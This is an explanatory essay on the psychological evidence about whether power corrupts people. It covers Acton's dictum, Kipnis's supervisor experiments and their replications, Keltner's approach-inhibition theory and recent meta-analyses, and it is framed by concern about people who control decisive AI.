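# Does power corrupt? The psychological evidence and what it implies for people who control decisive AI

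## Acton's claim and how psychologists test it

The idea that power corrupts goes back at least to Plato, who wanted to bar from office anyone who might be tempted to use it for private ends. The best-known version comes from Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, who wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. Psychologists have run experiments on the claim since the early 1970s, and they still disagree about what power does. Some think it makes people worse, some think it frees people to act as they already wished to, and some think it mostly goes to people already inclined to abuse it. The answer would matter most if a few people came to control decisive AI, meaning AI so capable that its controllers could override everyone else's opposition.

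### What Acton wrote

Acton's line comes from a private letter about church history. Mandell Creighton, a clergyman who later became a bishop, had written a history of the papacy. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Acton reviewed it critically in a journal that Creighton edited, and Creighton printed the review but objected in private. The *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* contains the letters in which they then argued the matter over a few days in April 1887.

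Acton complained that Creighton had made the later medieval popes look tolerant, although the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built the Inquisition. The underlying quarrel was about how to judge rulers. As Acton understood him, Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton wanted a presumption against the powerful that grew with their power, because the law had seldom reached them and only historians could hold them to account. He then wrote his famous sentence, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." His examples were two monarchs he would have hanged. Elizabeth I, by his account, asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan.

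Acton's dictum began as advice on the burden of proof. In an essay available from the online library Eliohs, the historian Herbert Butterfield pointed out a problem with using it that way. If power corrupts whoever holds it, a bad pope's power explains and excuses his conduct about as much as it counts against him.

Read as psychology, the passage makes three claims. The first is that power "tends to" corrupt, which a handful of upright rulers would not refute. The second is that more power brings more corruption, since Acton's presumption against the powerful rises with their power. The third is that absolute power always corrupts, or perhaps corrupts completely, since the wording allows either. Acton seems to have intended the distinction between tendency and certainty, because he goes on to write of "the tendency or the certainty of corruption by authority". An experiment can test the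 first claim by giving power to some people and not others, and the second by varying how much power people get. Nobody can hand out absolute power in a laboratory, so the evidence for the third has to come from history, and a single decent absolute ruler would refute it.

People who quote Acton often leave out the words "tends to". *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017), a survey of the psychological research, gives the line as "power corrupts, and absolute power corrupts absolutely", a stronger and less plausible claim than Acton's.

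Acton also wrote, in a remark people rarely quote, that great men are almost always bad men "even when they exercise influence and not ...". Holding office cannot explain that, and it sounds more like a claim about who becomes great. Creighton agreed that men in power almost always behave worse than the mass of people, and called the popes men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power". But he put much of the blame on their position. A pope acts for an institution, and Creighton thought wrongdoing on behalf of an institution was still wrong, though not quite the same as wrongdoing for oneself. The two men more or less agreed on what rulers do but disagreed on why, and psychologists are in roughly the same position now.

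### What counts as power, and what counts as corruption

Most psychologists define power as control over resources or outcomes that other people care about, when those people have less control over one's own outcomes. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, define it as the relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, think this is too narrow, since a celebrity who walks into a restaurant changes how the other diners behave without controlling anything they need. They instead define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. They have a point about charismatic leaders, but most experiments that give people power give them control over someone's money, work or prospects, so their findings are mostly about that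 kind of power.

A small-town official who approves building permits has power because builders cannot earn until she signs, and they have no such control over her. Her power is authority, meaning that it comes from an institutional role, and she will lose it when she leaves the job. If everybody dislikes her, she has little status, which is the respect and esteem that other people grant. A retired surgeon in the same town may have plenty of status and no power over anyone. The official's sense of power, her own feeling of having it, may also be low if she spends her days worrying about her superiors and the rule book. Guinote reports evidence that caregivers, including teachers, who hold power over children but feel powerless use more punishment.

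Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, tested people in something like the official's position. They told 213 students that each would work with an unseen partner in a virtual consulting firm. Some were made "Idea Producers" and read that other students admired the role, while the rest were made "Workers" and read that others looked down on it. Each student chose which tasks the partner had to perform to qualify for a $50 prize draw. In the high-power condition the partner could do nothing in return, while in the low-power condition the partner could remove the student's name from the same draw. An earlier group had rated five of the ten tasks as demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times.

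Students with power and no status picked 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, compared with 0.67 for students with both. Among students with little power, status made no detectable difference. Fast and colleagues suggest that a lack of respect may help to explain the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. One experiment with students and a prize draw is weak evidence for that. But it gives researchers a reason to treat power and status separately, because a study that combines them could miss an effect that depends on having one without the other.

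Corruption also needs careful definition, because studies measure different things under that name. In some, researchers record how much money people keep when they divide a sum with others. In others, they look at rule-breaking or ask how acceptable it would be to cheat on one's taxes. Still others, including those by Fast and colleagues and the experiments by the psychologist David Kipnis that opened the field, examine how power holders rate and treat the people under them. The everyday meaning, abuse of an office for private gain, is hard to study in a laboratory because student volunteers hold no office. Sturm and Antonakis come closest to it, since they treat power holders as corrupt if they violate a social norm to enrich themselves at the expense of the common good.

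These measures can give different results. Someone who keeps eight dollars out of ten, in a game whose rules permit it, has been selfish but has broken no rule. None of the measures fits Acton's cases very well. His popes persecuted heretics and his monarchs ordered killings, and if Creighton was right, they did much of this for the sake of a church or a state. A study that counts dollars kept would not detect the wrongdoing of an inquisitor who took nothing for himself.

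### Three views of the same ruler

Theodor Schaarschmidt's *When Power Turns Toxic* (Scientific American, 2017) illustrates the question with the career of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Turkish president. Early on, foreign observers saw him as a reformer who abolished the death penalty and strengthened free-speech law. After a decade in power, he imprisoned hundreds of police officers, prosecutors, journalists and generals, and blocked Twitter.

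On the change view, holding power made him behave worse than he would have otherwise. On the character view, he held much the same values all along, and they showed once fewer people could stop him. On the selection view, people with authoritarian leanings are more likely to reach the top in Turkish politics, as they are in politics elsewhere. All three views fit the story as told, and researchers can tell them apart only by observing people before they gain power or by assigning power at random.

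| View | The person before gaining power | The same person afterwards | If a lottery assigns the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | No worse than anyone else | Worse, even if well-meaning before | Winners behave worse on average than losers |
| Character | Holds values that circumstances keep in check | Acts more on those values, for better or worse | Winners differ more from one another; the average may not move |
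| Selection | Already readier to abuse power than people who never seek it | Same inclinations, more chances to act on them | The lottery removes the effect, so winners resemble losers |

A mild candidate can become a harsh president because power changed them or because it revealed their character, so comparing behaviour before and after can't separate the two explanations. Researchers also need a measure of the person's values taken before they gained power. If character is what matters, that measure should predict how their behaviour changes, and generous people should become more generous. If power itself corrupts, generous people should get worse too. Testing the selection view requires comparing people who will later hold power with people who won't, before either group has any.

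The views can also be true together. A party might promote ruthless people, free them from scrutiny, and then make them worse. Much of the debate is about how much each process contributes.

### How researchers give people power

Comparing managers with their subordinates, or ministers with ordinary citizens, cannot show on its own whether power corrupts. If managers lie more, management may have made them liars, it may have let people who already lied do so safely, or liars may have been more likely to be promoted. Sturm and Antonakis describe this as a selection problem. People who are easily corrupted may seek power for what they can get out of it, so the comparison mixes the effect of power with the disposition of those who seek it. Following the same people through a promotion is better, because each person serves as their own comparison. But promotions also bring more pay, pressure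 and temptation, and tend to come at a particular stage of life, so any of these could explain a change in behavior.

Experimenters get round selection by letting chance decide who has power. They do it in two quite different ways.

In a structural manipulation, participants get actual control over someone else's pay, tasks or outcomes. Susan Fiske and Eric Dépret had participants judge internship applicants, telling some that their opinion would carry 30 percent of the weight in the final decision and others that it would carry none. In other experiments, "managers" receive a fixed wage while their evaluations set the pay of "subordinates". Economists use the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The experimenter can raise the dictator's power by adding recipients or widening the range of permitted splits, so the game is one of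 the few tools suited to testing Acton's claim that more power corrupts more.

Power priming only makes people think about power. The standard version is the recall task from Galinsky et al. (2003), *From power to action*. Participants write about a time when they had power over somebody. A comparison group writes about a time when somebody had power over them, or about what they did yesterday. Galinsky et al. reason that nearly everyone has had power at some time, and that the experience has "metamorphic effects", Kipnis's name for changes in how power holders see themselves and the people under them. The task costs almost nothing to run, which helps explain why so many studies use it.

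Researchers disagree about whether the two methods measure the same thing. Guinote says that the various manipulations generally have similar effects. Sturm and Antonakis doubt that the recall task manipulates power at all. A student who has just written an essay about bossing someone around, unlike one who wrote about yesterday, can guess what the experiment is about and may then act the way she thinks powerful people act. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The usual check, having readers count the mentions of power in the essays, shows only that participants followed the instructions. Sturm and Antonakis add that even matching results from priming and real control would not prove the priming results genuine. Their doubts look better supported now than in 2015, because large attempts to repeat several priming results have since failed.

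Structural manipulations also have limits. The stakes are small, the power lasts for minutes, and participants know that a researcher is in charge. Random assignment makes the method trustworthy, but it also gives power to people who would never have run for office. If the selection view is right, laboratory experiments will therefore understate how badly actual rulers behave. And if power makes selfish people more selfish and generous people more generous, the two changes can cancel out, so an experimenter who looks only at the average will conclude that power has no effect.

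### Reading the numbers

An effect size (*d* or *g*) is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In the experiment by Fast and colleagues, the two powerful groups differed by 0.45 demeaning tasks and the standard deviation was about 1.2, so *d* was a little under 0.4. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one without status would be the more demeaning about six times in ten. The difference had a *p*-value of .03, which means that if status had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below .05.

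A replication runs an earlier study again, usually with more people, to see whether it gets the same result. A researcher needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4, and nearly 400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The two powerful groups in Fast and colleagues' experiment had 113 people between them, so even if the effect is real and as large as it looked, a rerun of the same size would find it only a little more than half the time. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against an effect unless the replication is large.

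Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting data. Without it, a researcher who measured five kinds of bad behaviour can report only the one that gave a significant result, or exclude a few unusual participants after seeing how their data affect the result, and may do so in good faith. Preregistration was rare in psychology until the mid-2010s, so most classic studies of power lack it.

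Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to print, significant results more often than null ones. It also inflates published effect sizes. With 50 people in each group, a difference has to reach about *d* = 0.4 to be significant. If the true effect of power on some behaviour were 0.2, any study this small that was published because it detected the effect would have overstated it by a factor of two or more, even if the researchers reported their data honestly.

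## Kipnis's experiments on people given authority over workers

David Kipnis of Temple University published his first experiment on power, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in 1972. Psychologists had done very little research on how holding power changes the way people see themselves and those beneath them. Kipnis thought the framers of the American constitution had separated the branches of government because they feared what too much power would do. In the experiment, Kipnis had 28 students supervise workers and gave half of the students formal powers over their workers.

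### The simulated business

Each student supervised four workers who were supposedly in another building but did not exist. Kipnis had invented their production figures, which showed all four beating the company's minimum standard. Half of the students could raise or cut a worker's pay, transfer the worker or fire him. The other half had the same job without those powers, so they could only persuade. Afterwards the students rated the workers' abilities and value to the company, and said whether they would rehire or promote them. Kipnis also asked the students why they thought the workers had made an effort, whether they would like to meet the workers over a coffee or a coke, and how they felt about themselves.

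Accounts disagree about who the students were. The abstract of Kipnis's paper describes undergraduates. *Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes* (Festa, 1991), a doctoral dissertation that tested Kipnis's ideas, says they were third- and fourth-year undergraduates. *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* (MacLellan, 2013) calls them MBA students in one place and business students in another. They were probably undergraduates studying business. MacLellan worried that business students might be unusually manipulative, which could have distorted the result. But Kipnis compared students who had powers with students who did not, so a taste for manipulation cannot by itself explain the difference. It could still mean that nurses or teachers would react differently.

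Students with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers, and only 32, or 16 percent, relied on persuasion. Students without powers used persuasion every time, but they had no alternative, so comparing the groups means little. Kipnis did find that students who could choose between talking and using their powers usually used their powers.

The students with powers also rated their workers significantly lower than the students without powers did. Among them, those who tried hardest to influence the workers thought least of them. Students without powers were almost three times as likely to say that the workers worked hard because they were motivated, while those with powers tended to credit something external such as pay. When Kipnis asked about meeting the workers for a drink, 79 percent of the students without powers were interested, compared with 35 percent of those with powers.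 He had also expected power to raise the students' self-esteem, but it did not.

With 14 students in each group, Kipnis could detect only differences of nearly 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the published gap in ratings is probably larger than the true one. The result about meeting for a drink is borderline, because the percentages work out to 5 of 14 students and 11 of 14, a difference with a *p*-value of about .05.

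### From giving orders to thinking less of people

Kipnis explained his results as a sequence that begins when people with the means to control others use those means. When the others comply, the power holder concludes that his own orders or money made them do it. He then thinks less of people who seem to need controlling and prefers to keep his distance. Later researchers took up these "metamorphic effects." In approach-inhibition theory, which came three decades later, power makes people less inhibited, whereas Kipnis's account depends on what power holders come to believe about others.

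In 1987 Kipnis wrote that power holders may refuse to share power even if they dislike controlling people, because they believe the others are incapable of taking part in decisions. If he is right, a well-meaning person could become a bad ruler through a series of honest mistakes, without ever being greedy or cruel. This is about the strongest form of the view that power changes people.

The experiment supports some steps in this sequence better than others. Kipnis decided who got the powers, so he could measure the effect of having them, but he did not control how often each student used them or what each student believed about the results. A student who took a dislike to his workers might have sent them more orders because of it, which would also explain why the most active supervisors gave the lowest ratings.

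The students' use of their powers was not obviously corrupt. A manager who offers a raise for better work is doing her job, and Kipnis's own explanation of his findings refers to the students' control of pay raises. He counted how often students used their powers, which doesn't measure how often they abused them.

It is also hard to condemn the students for taking credit for the result. Kipnis himself wrote in 1984 that if a manager insists on something and the employee does it, "a reasonable inference" is that the order was the cause. The students' orders had no effect, because the production figures were fictitious, but the students had no way of knowing that.

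Lloyd Strickland had found something similar in 1958. Students in his experiment supervised two workers, also fictitious, doing dull arithmetic. The rules let a student check one worker on nine trials out of ten and the other on only two. Strickland then told the students that both workers had produced the same amount. The students trusted the closely watched worker less, and when they could later choose whom to check, they tended to choose him again.

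Arie Kruglanski suggested three possible reasons for this in 1970. The students might be reasoning sensibly from what they had seen, trying to justify having treated someone with distrust, or expecting the watched worker to resent them. According to Festa, Kruglanski's two experiments supported only the first. That explanation makes sense because a supervisor has good evidence that the unwatched worker works without prompting, but no evidence either way about the watched one.

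The supervisor's mistake is to treat this lack of evidence as a sign of laziness. If he keeps checking the same man, he will never see what that man does unprompted, so nothing can correct his opinion. Kipnis seems to have recognised this danger. In 1987 he listed the conditions under which he thought metamorphic effects were most likely, and one was that nobody checks whether the control works. The others were that people use the control routinely, that its targets do not know about it or have not agreed to it, and that it reduces their say over their own behaviour.

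Kipnis's case that power corrupts rests mostly on powerful people thinking less of their workers. Some of that lower opinion might be fair, since a worker who needs a raise to produce the same amount as another is worth a little less to the company. But the raise has no bearing on his ability, and it is a poor reason for not wanting to have coffee with him. Kipnis guessed that the lower opinion arose because Westerners like to believe in their own free will and "at some level feel contemptuous" of people who seem to lack it, but his experiment did not test this.

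Alternatively, some of Kipnis's students may have kept their distance from workers to avoid a grudge. A student who has just threatened to dock someone's pay may expect coffee with that person to be awkward. In one of Kruglanski's experiments, supervisors predicted how much the worker they checked most often would like them, and those who could punish predicted less liking than those who could reward. Kipnis's students could do both, so some of them may have expected to be disliked.

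### Does taking credit lead to contempt?

Festa tested the sequence on people leading real subordinates. He had 131 leaders each direct two people on a problem-solving task about baseball statistics, and told them to lead either autocratically or democratically. He then gave every group a fake score. The leaders rated who had mattered more to the result on a seven-point scale, where anything below four meant the leader. Autocratic leaders averaged 3.85 and democratic ones 4.52. Leading autocratically made people credit themselves more, as Kipnis predicted, although both averages were close to the middle.

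The rest of the sequence did not occur. Autocratic leaders rated their subordinates' performance slightly higher than democratic leaders (3.64 against 3.49), though the difference was not significant at the usual level. Both groups of leaders wanted the same social distance from their subordinates, averaging 2.43. The ratings depended instead on the fake score. Leaders who heard that their group had done well rated everyone higher, including themselves.

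Festa's study is much larger than Kipnis's, but its conditions were different. Festa's leaders were told which leadership style to act out, and they could not raise anyone's pay or fire anyone. A leader whose script tells her to be bossy can attribute her bossiness to the script instead of deciding that her subordinates required it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that taking credit for someone's work is enough to make people look down on them.

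An earlier experiment by Kipnis and three colleagues, published in 1981, had supported his account somewhat better. Students led groups of five others in making paper aeroplanes, again under instructions to be autocratic or democratic. The leaders' ratings of their workers depended mainly on whether they thought the workers were self-motivated, which fits Kipnis's account. But the assigned style was only weakly related to those beliefs and ratings, with correlations of about 0.16 and 0.14. The correlations rose to 0.36 and 0.31 when the experimenters used reports of how the leaders had behaved. That is weaker evidence, because thinking badly of their group may have made leaders more domineering.

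John McFillen's 1978 experiment also counts against the idea that simply having power changes how people see their workers. Supervisors oversaw two fictitious workers who were succeeding and two who were failing. Some supervisors could reward, some could punish and some could do both, but the kind of power they had made no systematic difference to how they saw the workers. They judged mostly by performance. Every supervisor had some kind of power, though, so there was no powerless group for comparison, and McFillen allowed that using power might still change people's opinions.

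### Couples, housewives and *The Powerholders*

In *Metamorphic Effects of Power* (1976), Kipnis, Patricia Castell, Mary Gergen and Donna Mauch studied the idea outside the laboratory, among dating and married couples and housewives who employed housemaids. Among the couples, people who used strong tactics, meaning demands and orders rather than requests, had more control over decisions. They also expressed less affection and thought less well of their partners.

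These relationships mattered to the people in them, and some had lasted for years, unlike an hour spent supervising imaginary workers. But nobody assigned the tactics, and as Festa points out, people may give orders to a partner because they already have a low opinion of him or her. A relationship that is going badly for some other reason could also produce both the orders and the low opinion. The 1972 experiment does not settle whether the orders or the low opinion came first, because it gave people formal powers over strangers, whereas a husband who starts giving his wife orders has not been given any new powers.

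Kipnis set out the whole argument in a book, *The Powerholders*, the same year. He thought other writers had noticed the metamorphic effects of power long before psychologists did, and cited Sophocles, Thucydides, and accounts of the lives of Stalin and John D. Rockefeller. The social scientist Brian Martin summarized the book's central claim in a 1992 review for *Freedom*, an anarchist newspaper. In his summary, people generally regard running one's own life as part of being fully human. Someone who controls others comes to see them as not running their own lives, and so as deserving less respect, which makes them easier to exploit.

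Martin describes experiments in which the "boss" rated a worker who seemed self-motivated much higher than one who seemed to work only under instruction, although both had done the same work. He adds that Kipnis looked at couples, managers and the protagonists of Shakespeare's plays, and that the results "are always the same." That overstated the evidence even in 1992, because Festa had already reported autocratic leaders who thought no worse of their subordinates. Shakespeare's plays can illustrate a theory about power but can't test it, because Shakespeare decided how power would affect his characters.

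Kipnis was pessimistic about remedies because, he argued, the usual proposals ignore what power does to the person who holds it. In a later book on technology, he extended this worry to tools of surveillance and repression, which he said also encourage their operators to think of the people being controlled as having no will of their own. Both arguments depend on his claim that controlling people leads to contempt for them, which is the part of his account with the most mixed evidence.

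### MacLellan's attempt to repeat the experiment

Matthew MacLellan, an undergraduate at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, looked for a replication of the 1972 study and found none. The specialists he wrote to didn't know of one either, so in 2013 he ran a pilot. He emailed everyone in the MBA and international development programmes at two universities, offering a ten-dollar gift card for an hour's work, and recruited seven participants.

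Each of the seven supervisors oversaw two invented workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles in the next room. After each of the first two rounds, the supervisor emailed each worker instructions or encouragement, for 28 emails in all. Four supervisors could offer a two-dollar raise, threaten a two-dollar deduction or fire a worker. The other three could only use persuasion.

MacLellan reported that supervisors used institutional power in only two of the 28 emails, one from each group, whereas Kipnis's powerful students used it in 84 percent of their attempts to influence workers. He suggested that managers had become less willing to use power openly in the forty years between the studies. But he counted only threats. All four supervisors with powers had offered their workers a raise, which was one of the institutional powers in Kipnis's study. If MacLellan had included those offers,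 all four would have counted as using their power, and much of the contrast with 1972 might disappear.

He also found no significant difference between the two groups in how they rated the workers or themselves, but with groups of four and three, he had little chance of finding one. On the question about meeting for a drink, for example, the difference would be significant only if all three supervisors without powers said yes and all four with powers said no. Even if Kipnis's percentages were exactly right, that would happen less than one time in ten.

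The procedure also had problems. Three of the seven supervisors openly doubted that the workers existed. All of Kipnis's workers had exceeded the standard, but one of MacLellan's invented workers fell below it in both rounds that required a response, which gave the supervisors an ordinary reason to be dissatisfied. They had little reason beyond pride to care how many Sudoku squares anybody filled in. MacLellan recommended that any larger version tie the supervisor's reward to the workers' output, and later experimenters have studied power with real money at stake.

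## Keltner's theory that power makes people less inhibited

Kipnis argued that power does harm by changing what supervisors believe about the people they control. In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson offered an explanation that doesn't depend on such beliefs. They argued that people with power get more of what they want and meet less resistance, and so become less inhibited. Their theory is simpler than Kipnis's and covers far more, including powerful people's moods, table manners and willingness to take risks. It quickly became the main framework for research on power.

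### How the theory works

The theory draws on motivation research, particularly Jeffrey Gray's idea that people have one mental system for pursuing rewards and another for holding back. *Avoidant authority*, a paper on power and uncertain decisions, describes a later version of Gray's model, in which anything that looks good triggers the approach system and anything that looks bad triggers a fight, flight or freeze response. When something looks both good and bad, the inhibition system deals with the conflict. For example, a job applicant who wants the last slice of cake at an interview lunch hesitates because taking it looks both good and bad.

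Keltner and colleagues argued that power shifts this balance towards approach. Power brings rewards, and also freedom, because few people can punish or obstruct a powerful person. Both activate the approach system, which affects mood, attention, thinking and behaviour. People without power face more threats and constraints, which activate the inhibition system. Builders are mostly polite to the small-town official who approves building permits, so she says what she thinks and jokes with them, while a builder waiting for her signature watches her face and thinks before he answers.

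The paper sets out twelve propositions, ten of which come in pairs.

| What changes | With more power | With less power |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | More positive feeling, and more open display of it | More negative feeling, and more open display of it |
| Attention | More sensitive to rewards | More sensitive to threats and punishment |
| View of other people | Sees them as a means to one's own ends | Sees oneself as a means to their ends |
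| Judging people | Quick and automatic | Slow and deliberate |
| Action | Goes after what one wants | Holds back |
| Consistency | Acts more alike from one situation to the next | No separate proposition |
| Manners and rules | More likely to behave in socially inappropriate ways | No separate proposition |

A decent ruler could show most of these effects. Only seeing people as a means to one's own ends and behaving inappropriately come close to what Acton meant by corruption, and inappropriate behavior includes a lot of harmless rudeness.

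Some of the original support was indirect. Keltner and colleagues cited a study of US Supreme Court opinions, in which justices writing for a minority of the court reasoned in more complex ways than those writing for a unanimous court. That fits the claim that people with less power think more carefully. But a justice writing for a unanimous court has no opposing opinion to answer, and the case may have been easy.

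The theory also predicts that power will reduce inhibition less in people who must account for their decisions or who could easily lose their position. Keltner and colleagues expected the effect to vary with culture and personality too.

### The power paradox

Keltner later built on the theory to argue that people gain power by attending to others, and that having power then makes them stop. He calls this the power paradox.

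In *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) argue that groups tend to grant power to members who advance the group's interests, because strength alone isn't enough to stay on top. Among chimpanzees and bonobos, weaker animals can form alliances against a strong one. Humans can do the same, and they can also talk about a leader behind his back. Groups use reputation and gossip to restrain members who have power, and may ally against one who stops being useful. Keltner and colleagues add that people often restrain themselves by keeping a modest opinion of how much power they have.

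Keltner applied approach-inhibition theory in his 2016 book *The Power Paradox*, arguing that people who feel powerful lose their focus on others, become rude and greedy, and so lose the esteem that got them their power. He compared the experience of power to "a form of brain damage", because some patients with injured frontal lobes also start swearing, shoplifting and making passes at strangers. The comparison goes too far, because the patients' injuries are lasting, while most experiments on power change someone's position for an hour or less.

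Keltner's excerpt also states Acton's claim in two ways. It says that power corrupts people if they lose sight of the habits that earned it, but also, without any condition, that "Absolute power does indeed corrupt absolutely". His studies support the first claim at most, since nobody in them had absolute power.

The evidence for the first half comes mainly from watching groups form. In one study in the 2008 paper, 48 members of a fraternity rated each other's power and then teased one another in groups of four. Their friends saw the more playful and engaging teasers as more powerful, whether they were new or longstanding members. In another, Anderson and colleagues followed a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed student residence. They expected outgoing students to rise, and this happened in both the fraternity and the sorority.

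These findings don't fully support the paradox. Being outgoing is different from serving other people's interests, and the students rated one another on influence, prominence and respect, which are closer to status than to control over anyone's money or prospects. So Keltner shows that likeable people gain status, then argues from other experiments that control over others makes people unpleasant. The difference matters because a fraternity member who becomes obnoxious will probably lose his friends' respect, while a supervisor who does so can still dock employees' pay.

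Shankar Vedantam, interviewing Keltner for Hidden Brain's *The Perils of Power*, raised much the same problem. Vedantam said he listens to Doctors Without Borders because he respects it, though it can't fire him. Someone who can take away your freedom has a different kind of power. Gossip and alliances work best against people who depend on their group's goodwill, and much less well against a president who can imprison journalists.

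### Early tests, including the biscuits

Part of the theory is close to true by definition. Galinsky et al. define power as the ability to control resources "without social interference", so a person with power is automatically freer to act. The more interesting claim is that powerful people also act more freely in matters where their power gives them no extra rights. For example, chairing a discussion doesn't give a student more right to the last biscuit than anyone else in the room.

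Cameron Anderson and Jennifer Berdahl published one of the first tests, *The experience of power*, in 2002. In two studies of people working in pairs, those who controlled more resources or had more dominant personalities were more likely to say what they really thought. They were also in better moods, more likely to believe that their partner was attracted to them, and less likely to think that their partner was angry. Most of these differences depended on how powerful people felt.

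The results for resources are better evidence of what power does than the results for dominant people, because researchers can assign resources to participants but can't assign personalities. The results for dominant people may only show what dominant people are like. The results for resources support the theory's claims about mood and openness, but they don't show anybody behaving corruptly, since telling a partner what you really think is usually a virtue.

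The most famous evidence is an experiment by Dan Ward and Keltner, which the writer Michael Lewis described in a 2012 graduation speech. As Lewis told it, the researchers put students in teams of three, arbitrarily made one of them the leader, and had each team discuss a problem such as what to do about academic cheating. After half an hour, the researchers brought in four biscuits, and "with incredible consistency" the leader ate the extra one, mouth open and dropping crumbs. Keltner himself wrote only that people with power were nearly twice as likely to take a second biscuit. If somebody always took the spare, that would mean the leader took it about half the time.

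Nobody can check either account. Johnson (2021) asked an online forum *Is the story of the fourth cookie true*, and another user traced the study's history. Ward and Keltner never published the study, and the 2003 paper cites only an unpublished manuscript from 1998. Keltner had lost contact with Ward, who had the details. Keltner has sometimes said there were four biscuits and sometimes five. Worse, a graph in the 2003 paper shows powerful men eating fewer biscuits than powerless men, which contradicts the text. The study may well have found what Keltner remembers, but it should carry almost no weight as evidence.

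A later published experiment, *Legitimacy Crisis?*, is better evidence. It offered three biscuits to each pair of people. According to the results quoted in the forum discussion, people with power ate 1.03 biscuits on average and people without power ate 0.68, a difference of about half a standard deviation (*p* = .03). But the gap came mostly from pairs who were given no reason for the difference in power. In those pairs, the powerful ate 1.27 biscuits and the powerless 0.45. In pairs who were given a reason, the averages were 0.90 and 0.77, too close to distinguish statistically. The no-reason comparison involved only about two dozen people, so the size of its gap is unreliable. If the pattern is real, though, it is hard to explain by power alone, because people had power in both conditions. People may behave worse when their power looks arbitrary.

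### Are rich people worse?

Keltner also tested his ideas on social class, which he treats as a form of power that society grants. In 2012 he, Paul Piff and others published seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. In the best known, researchers watched drivers who came upon a pedestrian. According to Keltner, 46.2 percent of drivers of the most expensive cars ignored the pedestrian, and none of the drivers of the cheapest cars did. Other studies reported that upper-class people were more likely to lie and to take sweets meant for children.

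The percentages sound more precise than they are. A group of only thirteen drivers could produce a figure of 46.2 percent, and a group in which nobody misbehaved may also have been small. A car is also only a rough guide to its driver's wealth. A larger problem is that wealth has little to do with power here, because anyone driving a car has power over a person on foot, whatever the car cost.

Keltner's own studies of compassion are consistent with the driving study. Poorer students reported more compassion after watching a film about children with cancer, and they had a stronger response in the vagus nerve, which Keltner links to caring for others. These are measures of feeling, though, and people who feel more compassion may not help more.

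A much larger body of research on helping points the other way. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reported on a *Psychological Bulletin* paper by Junhui Wu and colleagues that combined the results of 471 studies, covering 60 societies and more than 2.3 million people. Higher-class people were more likely to give, volunteer or cooperate, but the correlation was tiny, at 0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1. If you split people into a richer and a poorer half, about 52 in 100 of the richer half would be more generous than the median person, compared with 48 in 100 of the poorer half.

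The result was slightly stronger for help that took time or money (0.079) than for good intentions (0.039). It almost disappeared when nobody was watching (0.016), so some of the generosity of the rich may be for show. Many of the studies were correlational, and richer people can better afford to give.

The two sets of findings can both be true, because the same person can donate to a hospital and cheat at dice. But Keltner made the broader claim that wealth and power reduce concern for other people, and a strong effect of that kind should have shown up among 2.3 million people. I expect that class makes little difference to how decent people are, and in any case it is a poor proxy for power.

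Experimenters can study the effects of power more directly by handing out advantages at random. For PBS's *The science behind why power corrupts*, the journalist Paul Solman played a game of Monopoly in which he collected $200 for passing "Go" and his opponent collected $100. He said that he began to behave antisocially, and Keltner told him that when you randomly give people power "all kinds of mischief ensues". Solman's opponent pointed out his bad behaviour as they played, which may have influenced how he remembered it. A single game is also too little evidence to test the theory, though it can illustrate it.

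### What hundreds of studies add up to

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, ran the first meta-analysis of research on how power affects people. They combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 separate samples in 432 manuscripts, with 269,534 participants. They tested eight predictions. Power should go with more attention to rewards, more automatic thinking, better moods and more disinhibited behaviour. It should also go with less attention to threats, less deliberate thinking, fewer bad moods and less inhibited behaviour.

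Sabey and colleagues concluded that the theory is well supported. Power's links with approach were larger than its links with inhibition, so power seems to draw people towards rewards more than it frees them from caution. Power also affected behaviour indirectly, through attention, thinking and feeling. Feeling accounted for most of this indirect effect, whereas the 2003 theory treats thinking and mood as parallel effects of power. In *Why power makes people bolder*, published by his university's W. P. Carey School of Business, Tyler Sabey said that psychologists had treated power as mostly a matter of thinking, whereas "we feel more than we think".

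The number of studies makes it unlikely that these patterns are flukes, but publication bias would still make a pooled estimate too high. Many experiments on power also rely on priming, which has a poor replication record. The result about feelings needs particular care. When people rate their power, cheerfulness and boldness in one questionnaire, being cheerful may make them feel powerful and act boldly. Statistical models can't easily distinguish this from power making people cheerful.

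The bigger limitation for deciding whether power corrupts is that none of the eight predictions is about misconduct. All eight could be true even if power didn't affect people's morals.

### People who hold power and people who feel it

Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 154 papers, 63 of them in Chinese, and looked only at behaviour. Overall, after a correction for unreliable measures, power had a correlation of 0.20 with approach behaviour (roughly equal to a *d* of 0.4) and −0.14 with inhibited behaviour. They also separated the power people actually held from the power they felt, and the two gave quite different results.

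| Kind of power | Correlation with approach behaviour | Correlation with inhibited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Felt power | 0.23 (154 samples) | −0.16 (63 samples) |
| Actual power | 0.09 (39 samples) | 0.09 (5 samples) |

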